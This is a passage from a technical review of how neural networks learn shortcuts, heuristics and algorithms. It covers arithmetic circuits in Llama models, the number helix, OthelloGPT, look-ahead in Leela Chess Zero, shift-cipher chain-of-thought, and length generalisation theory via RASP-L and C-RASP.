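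The theory has to explain why units grow one at a time. In some networks, including simplified attention layers, a unit grows faster as it gets larger, much like the equation dv/dt = v², where v is the unit's size. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second is still at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. In networks without non-linear units, the strongest pattern in the data grows fastest in all units at once, and weaker patterns follow.

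In this theory, a solution is simpler if it needs fewer units. For ReLU networks, a function with few bends is simple, which fits the preference for the single threshold in Shah and colleagues' data. Networks with large random initial weights generally start too far from the saddles to learn simpler solutions before more complex ones, and tanh networks probably do not follow this order in general. Zhang and colleagues derived the growth rates only for two-layer networks, though some deeper networks behaved similarly in simulations.

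Learning a shortcut first can also make it harder for a network to learn the rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for a simple case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The inputs are strings of bits, and the label indicates whether the first two bits differ (the XOR function). The third bit usually agrees with the label. A two-layer ReLU network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. It soon classifies most examples correctly and confidently, so their gradients shrink and the XOR part of the weights hardly grows. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network gets almost all of them wrong, even when it has enough data to have learned XOR without the shortcut.

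A preference for short programs would predict a much earlier switch from the shortcut to the rule. In Python, the shortcut is `x[2]` and the XOR rule is `x[0]^x[1]`, which is five characters, or 40 bits, longer. If 10 per cent of examples are exceptions, recording which ones the shortcut gets wrong takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the rule gives the shorter description after about 85 examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran a simulation with this share of exceptions and 5,000 new examples at every step, and the shortcut still dominated. They have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions is fixed, a network eventually learns XOR but also keeps the shortcut.

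### Phases in language models

Language models also learn simple statistics first. An n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it, so a unigram model uses only the word's frequency and a bigram model uses one preceding word. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50,000 frequencies to learn but 2.5 billion possible pairs. Longer n-grams are more accurate but take many more bits to describe.

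*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares n-gram probabilities with the predictions of more than 1,400 saved versions of language models. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included transformers and two other architectures. Their predictions most closely matched unigram probabilities early in training, then bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As the match with longer n-grams improved, the match with shorter ones declined, most of all in larger models.

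Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the preceding words together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' word probabilities. Any good predictor of text would correlate with these three quantities, because they are themselves good predictors, so this result does not mean that the models compute only these.

A theoretical result links these phases to the plateaus in smaller networks. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows that, when a task requires n-grams, the gradient is close to zero at transformer weights that implement a shorter n-gram rule, at least for long texts and large weights. Training can therefore stay near those weights for a while before it finds the full rule. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), transformers trained on an artificial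 grammar also began by predicting each symbol from the two before it.

### What a stronger penalty does

We can include regularisation in the two-part code by multiplying the bits for the model by a factor λ. In the earlier example, the network can leave the exceptions to the shortcut as errors, which adds 0.3 bits per example to the total, or store them in its weights, which adds about 0.3λ.

If λ is below 1, storing the exceptions gives a lower total. The total is then λ(100 + 0.3n) for the shortcut with its stored exceptions and 1,000λ for the rule, so λ cancels and the switch to the rule stays at 3,000 examples. The strength of weight decay likewise cancels from the critical dataset size in grokking, because both solutions fit all the training data.

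If λ is above 1, leaving the exceptions as errors gives a lower total than memorising them. The shortcut's total is then 100λ + 0.3n, and the switch to the rule comes at 3,000λ examples, which is 6,000 for λ = 2 and 30,000 for λ = 10. A penalty strong enough to stop the network from memorising exceptions therefore also delays the switch.

Experiments with weight decay partly support this prediction. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) trained networks on photographs with coloured borders that usually matched the class. Without the borders, accuracy was 58 to 69 per cent under weak weight decay and 26 to 44 per cent under strong weight decay. However, strong weight decay can also impair learning in general.

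In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), models had to tell whether the sum of a sequence of numbers was odd or even, and a shortcut based on a single number was available. With fairly strong weight decay, 21 runs of one small transformer reached the threshold for having learned the rule, but 15 of them soon fell back almost to the shortcut's level. Two-layer models learned the rule more often when the training data were more imbalanced, which the formula does not predict.

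The kind of penalty matters as well as its strength. In *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, Ortega (2026) trained a small network to separate images of the digit 0 from 1 and 2, with extra inputs carrying a shortcut that was right 95 per cent of the time. With SGD and an L2 penalty, a stronger penalty made the network rely more on the shortcut. Ortega then compared optimisers at the same training loss, using test images with the shortcut reversed. The shortcut occupied either 4 inputs or 196, with the same total strength. The network trained with SGD and L2 got 46.9 per cent right in both cases, while the one trained with AdamW got 76.8 per cent right with 4 inputs and 24.0 per cent with 196.

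The difference arises because AdamW's weight decay roughly limits the size of each weight to B. A unit's response to a shortcut spread evenly over k inputs is then at most B√k, which is 2B for 4 inputs and 14B for 196. AdamW therefore limits a shortcut concentrated in a few inputs but barely limits one spread over many, whereas an L2 penalty limits both equally.

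## Do trained language and game models compute with heuristics?

The shortcuts in small networks are often single features, such as a colour or one input bit. In larger models, researchers have found thousands of narrow rules working together. Some suspect that everything a trained network computes is a combination of heuristics, which is the strongest form of the heuristics hypothesis. These heuristics are small, local functions learned from the training data. Each layer has many of them, and later layers build on their outputs.

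Proponents admit that the hypothesis has a serious weakness, because any computation can be split into small enough rules. Even an exact sorting program runs on logic gates that each follow a trivial rule. In this form, the hypothesis fits every possible finding. Proponents could make it testable by limiting the heuristics, for example by requiring that each one depends on fewer than five others. For now, they mostly rely on the claim that people will be able to understand the rules they find.

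Circuit complexity theory suggests a better test. A logic circuit has a fixed size, so adding longer numbers requires a larger circuit. Theorists call a family of circuits uniform if one program can generate all of them. No single gate in an adder adds numbers, but the adder is an algorithm in this sense because a short program can produce the wiring for numbers of any length. By the same standard, a network's rules amount to an algorithm if a short description generates all of them and together they are always right. The trigonometric procedure for modular addition passes this test, since one formula covers all its frequencies. Rules that have to be listed one by one are closer to a lookup table.

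### How Llama3-8B subtracts 68 from 226

Nikankin and colleagues argued in detail that language models use heuristics to do arithmetic. They focused on Llama3-8B and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. Llama3-8B receives each of these numbers as a single token rather than as separate digits.

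The team used activation patching to locate the relevant parts of the model. They ran the model on one question, replaced the output of a single component with its output for another question, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved towards the other question's answer. The results depended on few attention heads but on most of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process each token position separately.

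They then kept only the important components and replaced the output of every other component with its average. The remaining circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, where 0 is the model with everything averaged and 1 is the intact model. Faithfulness is based on the right answer's score as a share of the highest score, so it could be high even if every answer were wrong, as long as the right answer always came a close second.

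When the model computes 226 − 68, units in the first MLP respond to properties of single numbers. One unit responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy information about the minus sign and the two numbers to the position of the equals sign. A simple classifier can read the answer from the model's internal state only at this last position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

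The heuristics are in these later layers, where about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough for high faithfulness. One of them is the unit that favours results between 150 and 180, and others respond to remainders or to particular digits. No single rule identifies the answer, but their combined effect can. For example, if one unit adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number with 5 as its tens digit, then 158 gets three points, while 155, 168 and 258 get two each.

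The team compared the 3,200 most important units for each operation with a catalogue of possible rules about ranges, remainders, digit patterns, identical operands and, for division, small sets of results. A unit matched a rule if the rule covered more than 60 per cent of the questions that activated the unit most. By this standard, 91 per cent of the units counted as heuristics. Some matches may be accidental, because the catalogue is large and the team set the threshold by judging false matches by hand.

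### Removing the rules

Ablations provide stronger evidence. Switching off all the units for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the questions it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and reduced accuracy on other questions by less. In another test, switching off the units whose heuristics applied to a particular question reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of units for unrelated heuristics.

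The questions the model got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right, but those units added slightly less to the right answer's score. The errors therefore seem to come from rules that misfire or contribute too little, rather than from having too few rules that cover the question. Llama3-8B answered 97 per cent of additions and 84 per cent of multiplications correctly, while GPT-J managed only 23 per cent of additions and 9 per cent of subtractions. Since the team searched for circuits using correctly answered questions, their results for GPT-J describe how it reaches its few right answers.

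Nikankin and colleagues also looked for an earlier mechanism that the heuristics might have replaced. They examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The heuristics developed gradually, and switching off 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. They found no sign of the change of mechanism seen in grokking, although they would have missed any change before step 23,000. They suggest that models may overfit to simple strategies learned early, and leave open whether regularisation could prevent this.

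### The same units in words and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models use separate heuristics for arithmetic written in symbols ("12 + 7"), as word problems and as code. It ranked the most important units for each format and found a compact set that all three share. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 shared units per layer and replacing the activations of the other units in the later MLP layers with their averages nearly restored the full model's performance.

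Accuracy still differs between formats. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4 per cent of multiplications written in symbols, 96.9 per cent in code and 65.3 per cent in words. To find out why, the team took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They then copied the activity of the shared units from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the same number of random units corrected almost none.

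Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures arise from different activity in a shared circuit. However, the copied activity comes from a run that had already solved the same problem, so it probably contains the answer. The experiment confirms that these units write the answer, but the original error could have occurred earlier, for instance when the model determined which numbers to multiply.

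### Which is longer, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, by Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), extends the question to a task with an obvious exact method, which is to convert both quantities to the same unit. The team tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The right answer depends on the sign of

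log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. With base-ten logarithms, 110 cm and 1.2 m give 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger. The numbers alone favour 110 cm, and the units alone favour 1.2 m.

The models were accurate when the quantities differed greatly but made many errors when they were close. Any imprecise method would produce this pattern, so the team also fitted simple linear formulas to the strength of a model's preference for one answer. The table gives the share of variation that each formula explained for Qwen3-4B-Base with metric lengths.

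| Information in the formula | All questions | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference between the quantities | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each quantity converted to a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact difference in numbers and in units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The crudest information predicts the model's preferences best. The exact difference predicts little in close comparisons, partly because it hardly varies there. But the last row shows that the model's preferences in these comparisons follow two yes-or-no cues, as we would expect if the model used heuristics.

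Sasaki and colleagues also changed the model's internal state. Replacing the parts that encode the difference in numbers and the difference in units steered its answers more reliably than replacing the parts that encode the two converted quantities. This result is weaker evidence for heuristics, because the team predicted each new answer by adding the two exact differences, which is the correct rule. The intervention supports the view that the model compares numbers and units separately before combining them. The fitted formulas provide the evidence that it does this crudely.

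### A helix of numbers

Some of the same models may also contain a version of the clock procedure that small transformers use for modular addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent each number a approximately by nine quantities: a itself, plus the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The linear term and one cosine-sine pair trace a helix, and they use the same word for the version with four pairs.

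For example, in the sum 36 + 59, the 36 lies at 216 degrees on the circle with period 10 and the 59 lies at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where every number ending in 5 lies. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and they add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The numbers 94 and 95 are easier to tell apart on the circle with period 10, where they are 36 degrees apart, than on the circle with period 100, where they are 3.6 degrees apart.

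To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the internal state for that number with the helix position of the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the complete state for the right number. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a fit using powers of that number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so having nine adjustable quantities does not by itself explain the result.

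In their account of GPT-J, a few attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer. At some layers, the nine-part helix for the sum described the model's state better than a statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

Kantamneni and Tegmark regard the helix for the sum as compelling evidence of the clock. The helix describes what enters and leaves layers 14 to 18, but reveals less about the calculation inside them. They were also able to model the inputs of individual units with helices, but a unit that applied the heuristic "the sum ends in 5" would have an input of this form too.

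The two accounts may therefore describe different stages of one process. A unit that is active when the result lies between 150 and 180 can respond this way only if earlier computation has already combined the two numbers, at least roughly. Naganna and colleagues assigned 2,304 heuristic labels to the shared addition units in Llama-3-8B for questions written in symbols, and 1,813 of them concern the result, while 491 concern the numbers being added. Nikankin and colleagues looked for heuristics in GPT-J from layer 17 onwards. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, nearly all of those layers read the sum from the helix. Many of the heuristics could thus be the last step of a trigonometric procedure. No experiment has tested this directly, and Nikankin's team considers the periodic features only part of a more complex mechanism.

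Even if the helix provides the core of the calculation, the procedure, though short to describe, does not work for every number. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes sharply at 100. The model solved 80.5 per cent of the sums below 100, a far higher share than in the test with numbers up to 300. The helix also explained less than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations.

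Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, similarly splits a calculation between separate paths. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path combines approximate values and gets roughly 92, while another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95.

Each path alone is a heuristic, but together they give the exact sum whenever the rough total is off by less than 5, because only one number with the right last digit lies that close. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how reliably the rough path stays within this limit. A model could implement such a method with the circles, since the one with period 10 gives the last digit and the one with period 100 gives the approximate size.

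### Legal moves in Othello

Board games make it easier to judge whether a set of rules is an algorithm, because the game's complete rules are known. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then become the player's. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. It has 25 million parameters and receives neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

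OthelloGPT reconstructs the board. A linear classifier applied to the output of the fourth of its eight layers can tell with over 99 per cent accuracy whether a square is empty, belongs to the player about to move or belongs to the opponent. Changing this internal board changes the moves the model predicts. The network therefore works out the position first and then the legal moves. Researchers who analysed it in 2024 found many separate rules at both stages.

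*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one rule from the first stage. If the last move was on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". This is a good guess, but it can be wrong because a disc on A4 may have captured a line in another direction. Later layers usually correct these errors.

At the second stage, 1,036 patterns can make a move legal. The 2024 team searched layers 4 to 6 for single units that detect these patterns for one particular square. They counted a pattern as matched if a unit detected it, alone or with a few others for the same square, with an F1 score above 0.99 (the score combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). Single units matched 75.2 per cent of the patterns. With all units included and a threshold of 0.9, 90.6 per cent matched.

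Switching off the pattern units in layers 3 to 6 reduced the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 per cent on average, though it affected other squares far less. Switching off units in the last layer raised the move's probability by 15 per cent, perhaps because the model had learned to spread its predictions evenly over all legal moves.

A short program can list all 1,036 patterns by going through the 64 squares, the eight directions and lines of one to six opposing discs, and keeping those that fit on the board. The network appears to store their results square by square instead of applying one general check everywhere, and it has ample room to do so, with about 24,000 parameters per pattern. However, any machine that checks all squares at once needs many local checks, so the pattern units look much like an algorithm written out in full. The guess about A4 is a heuristic in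 the stricter sense, because it can be false. It is a separate question whether eight layers are enough for an exact step-by-step reconstruction of the board.

OthelloGPT's top-ranked move is illegal in about 0.01 per cent of positions, a figure the 2024 team attributes to Li and colleagues. That is roughly one illegal move in 170 full games, whereas a simple program would make none. The team suspects that the errors occur in rare positions where the heuristics fail, but did not test this. It also could not rule out that the network contains a compact algorithm alongside the heuristics.

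### Extracting the rules automatically

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) replaced the manual search with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a unit's activity from a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether square D1 belongs to the opponent. For 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5, a tree with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in the unit's activity.

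This probably underestimates the number of rule-based units, because the trees are limited to four questions. Checking a line of three opposing discs takes five: one for the empty square, one for each of the three discs and one for the player's own disc at the end. Of the 1,036 patterns, 440 have a line at least this long, so a tree cannot check them completely.

When the team replaced the activity of the well-described units with the trees' predictions, OthelloGPT still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those units instead sharply reduced its accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

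A more specific test switched off the units for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. On the 48 squares outside the centre, this reduced the move's probability to less than 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific but far from complete, and Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also contribute. They mention circuits that track changes of ownership across moves without following such rules.

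### Looking ahead in chess

A chess player can choose a move by recognising a familiar pattern or by looking ahead. Conventional chess programs look ahead by searching through possible continuations. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, combines such a search with a neural network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network itself looks ahead when the search is switched off. In this setting, the network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, using a single pass through its 15 layers for each move.

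Leela is a transformer that treats each square as a token, so the researchers could change the information stored at one square. They selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela works out this sequence before choosing the first move, the information stored at h4 should affect that choice.

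The researchers disrupted a square by replacing its internal state with the state from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, disrupting the destination of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Disrupting the most important of the unrelated squares had an average effect of 0.55.

One attention head often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Blocking this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, including 22 for knights and 29 for rooks. Blocking the information that the relevant heads take from the third move's destination reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in 60 per cent of longer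 puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, a simple classifier trained on the trained network's internal states identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

These parts are more general than the pattern units in OthelloGPT, because a knight head follows knight moves from many squares. This generality and the interventions are good evidence for a reusable procedure. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives, as a search would. They also chose difficult positions in which simple rules were likely to fail. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Leela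 may rely on heuristics in ordinary positions and look ahead only in some tactical ones.

Leela's training may also have favoured look-ahead. The network learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine, so its training targets reflected possible continuations. OthelloGPT learned from random legal moves, and predicting these doesn't require planning.

### When models write out their steps

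Language models can also calculate over several passes by writing intermediate results and reading them back. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. For example, a shift of three turns CAT into FDW. The models had to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time.

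A shift of 13 is by far the most common shift cipher online, where people use it to hide spoilers. It also takes the most steps to decode, because a decoder can go round the alphabet in either direction, so a shift of 25 needs only one step forward. A model that relied on remembered examples should do best at 13, while one that counted along the alphabet and sometimes miscounted should do worst there.

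The models showed both effects. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew and rose again for shifts from 20 to 25, but it also peaked at 13. GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the answer, ranging from 26 per cent for improbable strings of letters to 70 per cent for common words, although decoding takes the same steps in both cases. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combine memorisation with a noisy form of reasoning and a preference for probable answers.

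GPT-4 failed completely on most shifts when it had to answer immediately. When it wrote out the letters first, its average accuracy rose to 32 per cent. If errors in different letters were independent, that would mean about 85 per cent accuracy per letter, since 0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the required arithmetic but did not apply it reliably to letters.

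Another possible explanation is that the models have heuristics for moving one letter along the alphabet and can chain only a few of them. This is similar to noisy reasoning. "Repeat the one-step rule k times" is a short description that covers every shift, so a model that follows it uses an algorithm, even if each step sometimes fails. The peak at 13 and the preference for common words are harder to explain this way and suggest separate shortcuts.

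The cipher study examined only what the models wrote, whereas the studies of internal mechanisms looked at single passes that produce a short answer or one move. Most of those models are small or several years old. The 2026 studies add newer open models, but Naganna and colleagues used only base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and Sasaki and colleagues asked for immediate answers. Sasaki's team explains that their method is hard to apply to models that reason at length, because the relevant information may be spread over many generated tokens.

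A model that uses heuristics within each forward pass can still carry out an algorithm over many passes. To add long numbers column by column, for example, it needs only a rule for moving to the next column and the answers to 200 cases (two digits, with or without a carry). Each pass could look up one of these answers, and the written steps would still form a correct procedure for any numbers that fit in the model's context.

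## Which algorithms are simple for a transformer?

A procedure that is short on an ordinary computer can be long or impossible for a transformer. A computer can repeat a step as many times as necessary, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers, each processing all positions of the input at once. We therefore need to know which algorithms are simple for a transformer before we can say that a trained one uses heuristics in place of a simple algorithm.

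The straightforward way to reconstruct an Othello board from a list of moves is to start with the opening position and update it after every move, up to 60 times. Each update depends on the previous board, because a move captures only discs that belong to the opponent at that moment. OthelloGPT has eight layers. When its fifth layer processes move 30, it can use what the first four layers computed for earlier moves, but not what the fifth or later layers computed for them. The model can therefore make at most one dependent update per layer, which is too few to follow this procedure through a whole game. This may be why its earlier layers produce guesses that later layers correct.

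### Replacing a loop with a shallow network

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, examined what a transformer can do instead. They studied finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read one symbol at a time. The next state depends only on the current state and the new symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t).

A recurrent network can apply the rule δ once per symbol. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it gives the same answers with a depth that grows more slowly than the input length T.

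One kind of shortcut works for every automaton. Each symbol stands for a function from the old state to the new one, and a network can combine these functions in pairs. For parity, a 0 means "keep" and a 1 means "flip". The string 11010010 becomes flip, flip, keep, flip, keep, keep, flip, keep. Combining neighbours gives keep, flip, keep, flip. A second round gives flip, flip, and a third gives keep, so the number of ones is even. Each doubling of the length adds one round, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the length T.

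Sixty Othello moves would take six rounds, which would fit into eight layers. But a combined function has to give the result for every state the automaton could be in, so the network's width grows with the number of states. An Othello board has up to 3⁶⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁰ states, so the network would be far too wide to build, though a more efficient exact method may exist.

For many automata, a transformer needs only a constant number of layers, however long the input is. To compute parity, for example, one attention head averages all the bits, which gives the number of ones if the input length is known. The next layer then looks up whether that number is odd. Liu and colleagues prove that every "solvable" automaton has a constant-depth shortcut. Their proof uses the Krohn-Rhodes theorem to break such automata into modular counters and resettable memory cells.

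Automata that track arbitrary permutations of five objects are not solvable. A transformer of constant depth and reasonable width can't simulate them on long inputs unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same, which most theorists doubt. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with gates that count their inputs. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates when their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

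### Where the shortcuts fail

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs predicted more than 99 per cent of states correctly on new sequences of the same length. Training was unstable, and some networks lost accuracy as it continued. The training data included the correct state after every symbol, so the early part of each sequence probably served as easier, shorter examples.

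The shortcut for parity contains a lookup table, because the network has to learn separately for each possible count whether it is odd or even. Only about one in 30,000 random 100-bit strings has fewer than 30 or more than 70 ones, so those counts hardly ever appear in training. Accuracy fell when the test strings contained unusual numbers of ones. It also fell sharply on longer strings, while a recurrent network (an LSTM) kept perfect accuracy in both tests. Randomly shifting the position codes during training helped with longer strings but did not solve the problem.

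The learned solution is thus partly an algorithm and partly a table. Counting the ones works for any string, but the table used in the last step covers only the counts that appeared in training. Liu and colleagues also got transformers to learn the step-by-step solution, by training them to write down each state and biasing their attention towards recent symbols. These transformers stayed accurate on unusual counts and longer strings.

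### A programming language for transformers

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose measuring an algorithm's simplicity by the length of its program in RASP-L, a language designed for transformers. RASP-L is a restricted version of an earlier language, RASP. A RASP-L program can change every symbol separately, or let each position gather information from earlier positions that meet a condition, as an attention layer does. It has no loops or branches. It can compare two positions or move to the next one, but can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

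Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably handle longer inputs than it saw in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on those data. In the simplest version, training finds the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data, much as in minimum description length. They use this to predict results and do not claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

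They tested seven tasks, training a new transformer for each:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Almost perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | At least 50% in half of runs at length 60, after training up to length 10 |
| Copy symbols that never repeat | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
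| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy strings of two repeating symbols | None known | Failed |
| Add decimal numbers | None known | No better than chance with five extra symbols |
| Parity | None known | No better than chance with five extra symbols |

A transformer can easily copy a string with no repeated symbols because it can take the last symbol it wrote, find it in the input and write the symbol that follows. When symbols repeat, the last symbol may appear in several places in the input, so it no longer identifies which symbol comes next.

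Another experiment compared RASP-L with a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the architecture. The task was to say whether all of 20 bits are 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so a rule that ignores them also fits the data. That rule is simpler as a polynomial, but in RASP-L, searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line, while ignoring five positions takes extra work. The transformer learned to check all 20 bits, and correctly classified every test string whose only 0 was among the last five. Zhou and colleagues note that this result does not hold for multilayer perceptrons.

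### Making addition and parity easier

Changing the format of a task can shorten the program that solves it. To add numbers in the usual format, a transformer has to find which two digits to add for each digit of the answer, which requires arithmetic on positions. Zhou and colleagues therefore put a letter before each digit as an index hint. The sum 54 + 37 becomes `a5b4+a3b7`, and the answer 91 becomes `a9b1`. The transformer can then find matching digits just by searching for the same letter.

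Carries remain a problem because the transformer writes the first digit of the answer before it has worked out the carries from the digits to its right. If it writes the answer backwards, as `b1a9`, each step needs only the current digits and the previous result.

With random numbers, hints alone were enough for networks to add longer numbers in either direction. But random numbers rarely produce long chains of carries, since a pair of digits passes on a carry without creating one only if it sums to 9, which happens one time in ten. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested sums such as 381 + 619, in which a carry passes through every column. On such sums with 50 digits, networks that wrote answers forwards failed, while most that wrote them backwards were perfect once their training had included numbers of more than 40 digits. Forward addition also worked when the training data included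 many long carry chains. The forward networks that failed had apparently learned a heuristic that was adequate for short chains.

For parity, the team combined hints with written steps. The string 00110 becomes `a0b0c1d1e0`, and the transformer writes `+c-d+`. It starts with a plus for "even", then writes the letter before each 1 and switches the sign. All runs trained on up to 40 bits were perfect at 50 bits. Written steps do not always help. Networks became worse at finding the most frequent symbol and took longer to train when the steps needed a longer program than the task itself.

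One limit of the conjecture is that no general method finds the shortest RASP-L program for a task, and failing to find a short one does not prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations chaotically and may not come across the useful one.

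### From a conjecture to a theorem

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture. They use a language called C-RASP, whose programs count how many earlier positions meet a condition and then compare the counts. For example, a program for balanced brackets checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two totals are equal at the end. A transformer can redo these counts and comparisons at every position, so it does not have to carry a count from step to step, as the LSTM with the leaky counter did.

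The theorem concerns an idealised form of training. For each length n, a learner chooses a transformer that is correct on every input of up to n/2 symbols and almost minimises a regulariser. The regulariser adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the sizes of the weights and the strength of attention that depends only on position. If a C-RASP program computes the target, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformers are correct on all inputs of up to n symbols. This works because the regulariser leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one eventually makes a mistake on a training input.

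The guarantee therefore requires a regulariser, different from ordinary weight decay, that penalises attention between distant positions. Standard training has no such penalty, though Huang and colleagues argue that the usual initial weights tend to keep this attention weak.

Another proof shows which tasks the theorem cannot cover. Suppose Alice knows the first half of an input and Bob knows the second. For any transformer of the permitted kind, Alice can send Bob everything he needs to continue the calculation in a message whose length grows only logarithmically with the input length. Copying an arbitrary string would require her to send the whole first half. This rules out copying and adding long numbers. Huang and colleagues separately rule out parity and a simple memory task, deciding whether the last symbol other than e was a b.

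Researchers trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 languages and tested them on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer strings only for the 13 languages with C-RASP programs.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that decides, for any finite automaton, whether an equivalent C-RASP program exists. The test distinguishes between very similar languages. For example, a program exists for the language whose strings are series of the blocks ab and bbaa, but not for the one whose blocks are ab and aabb.

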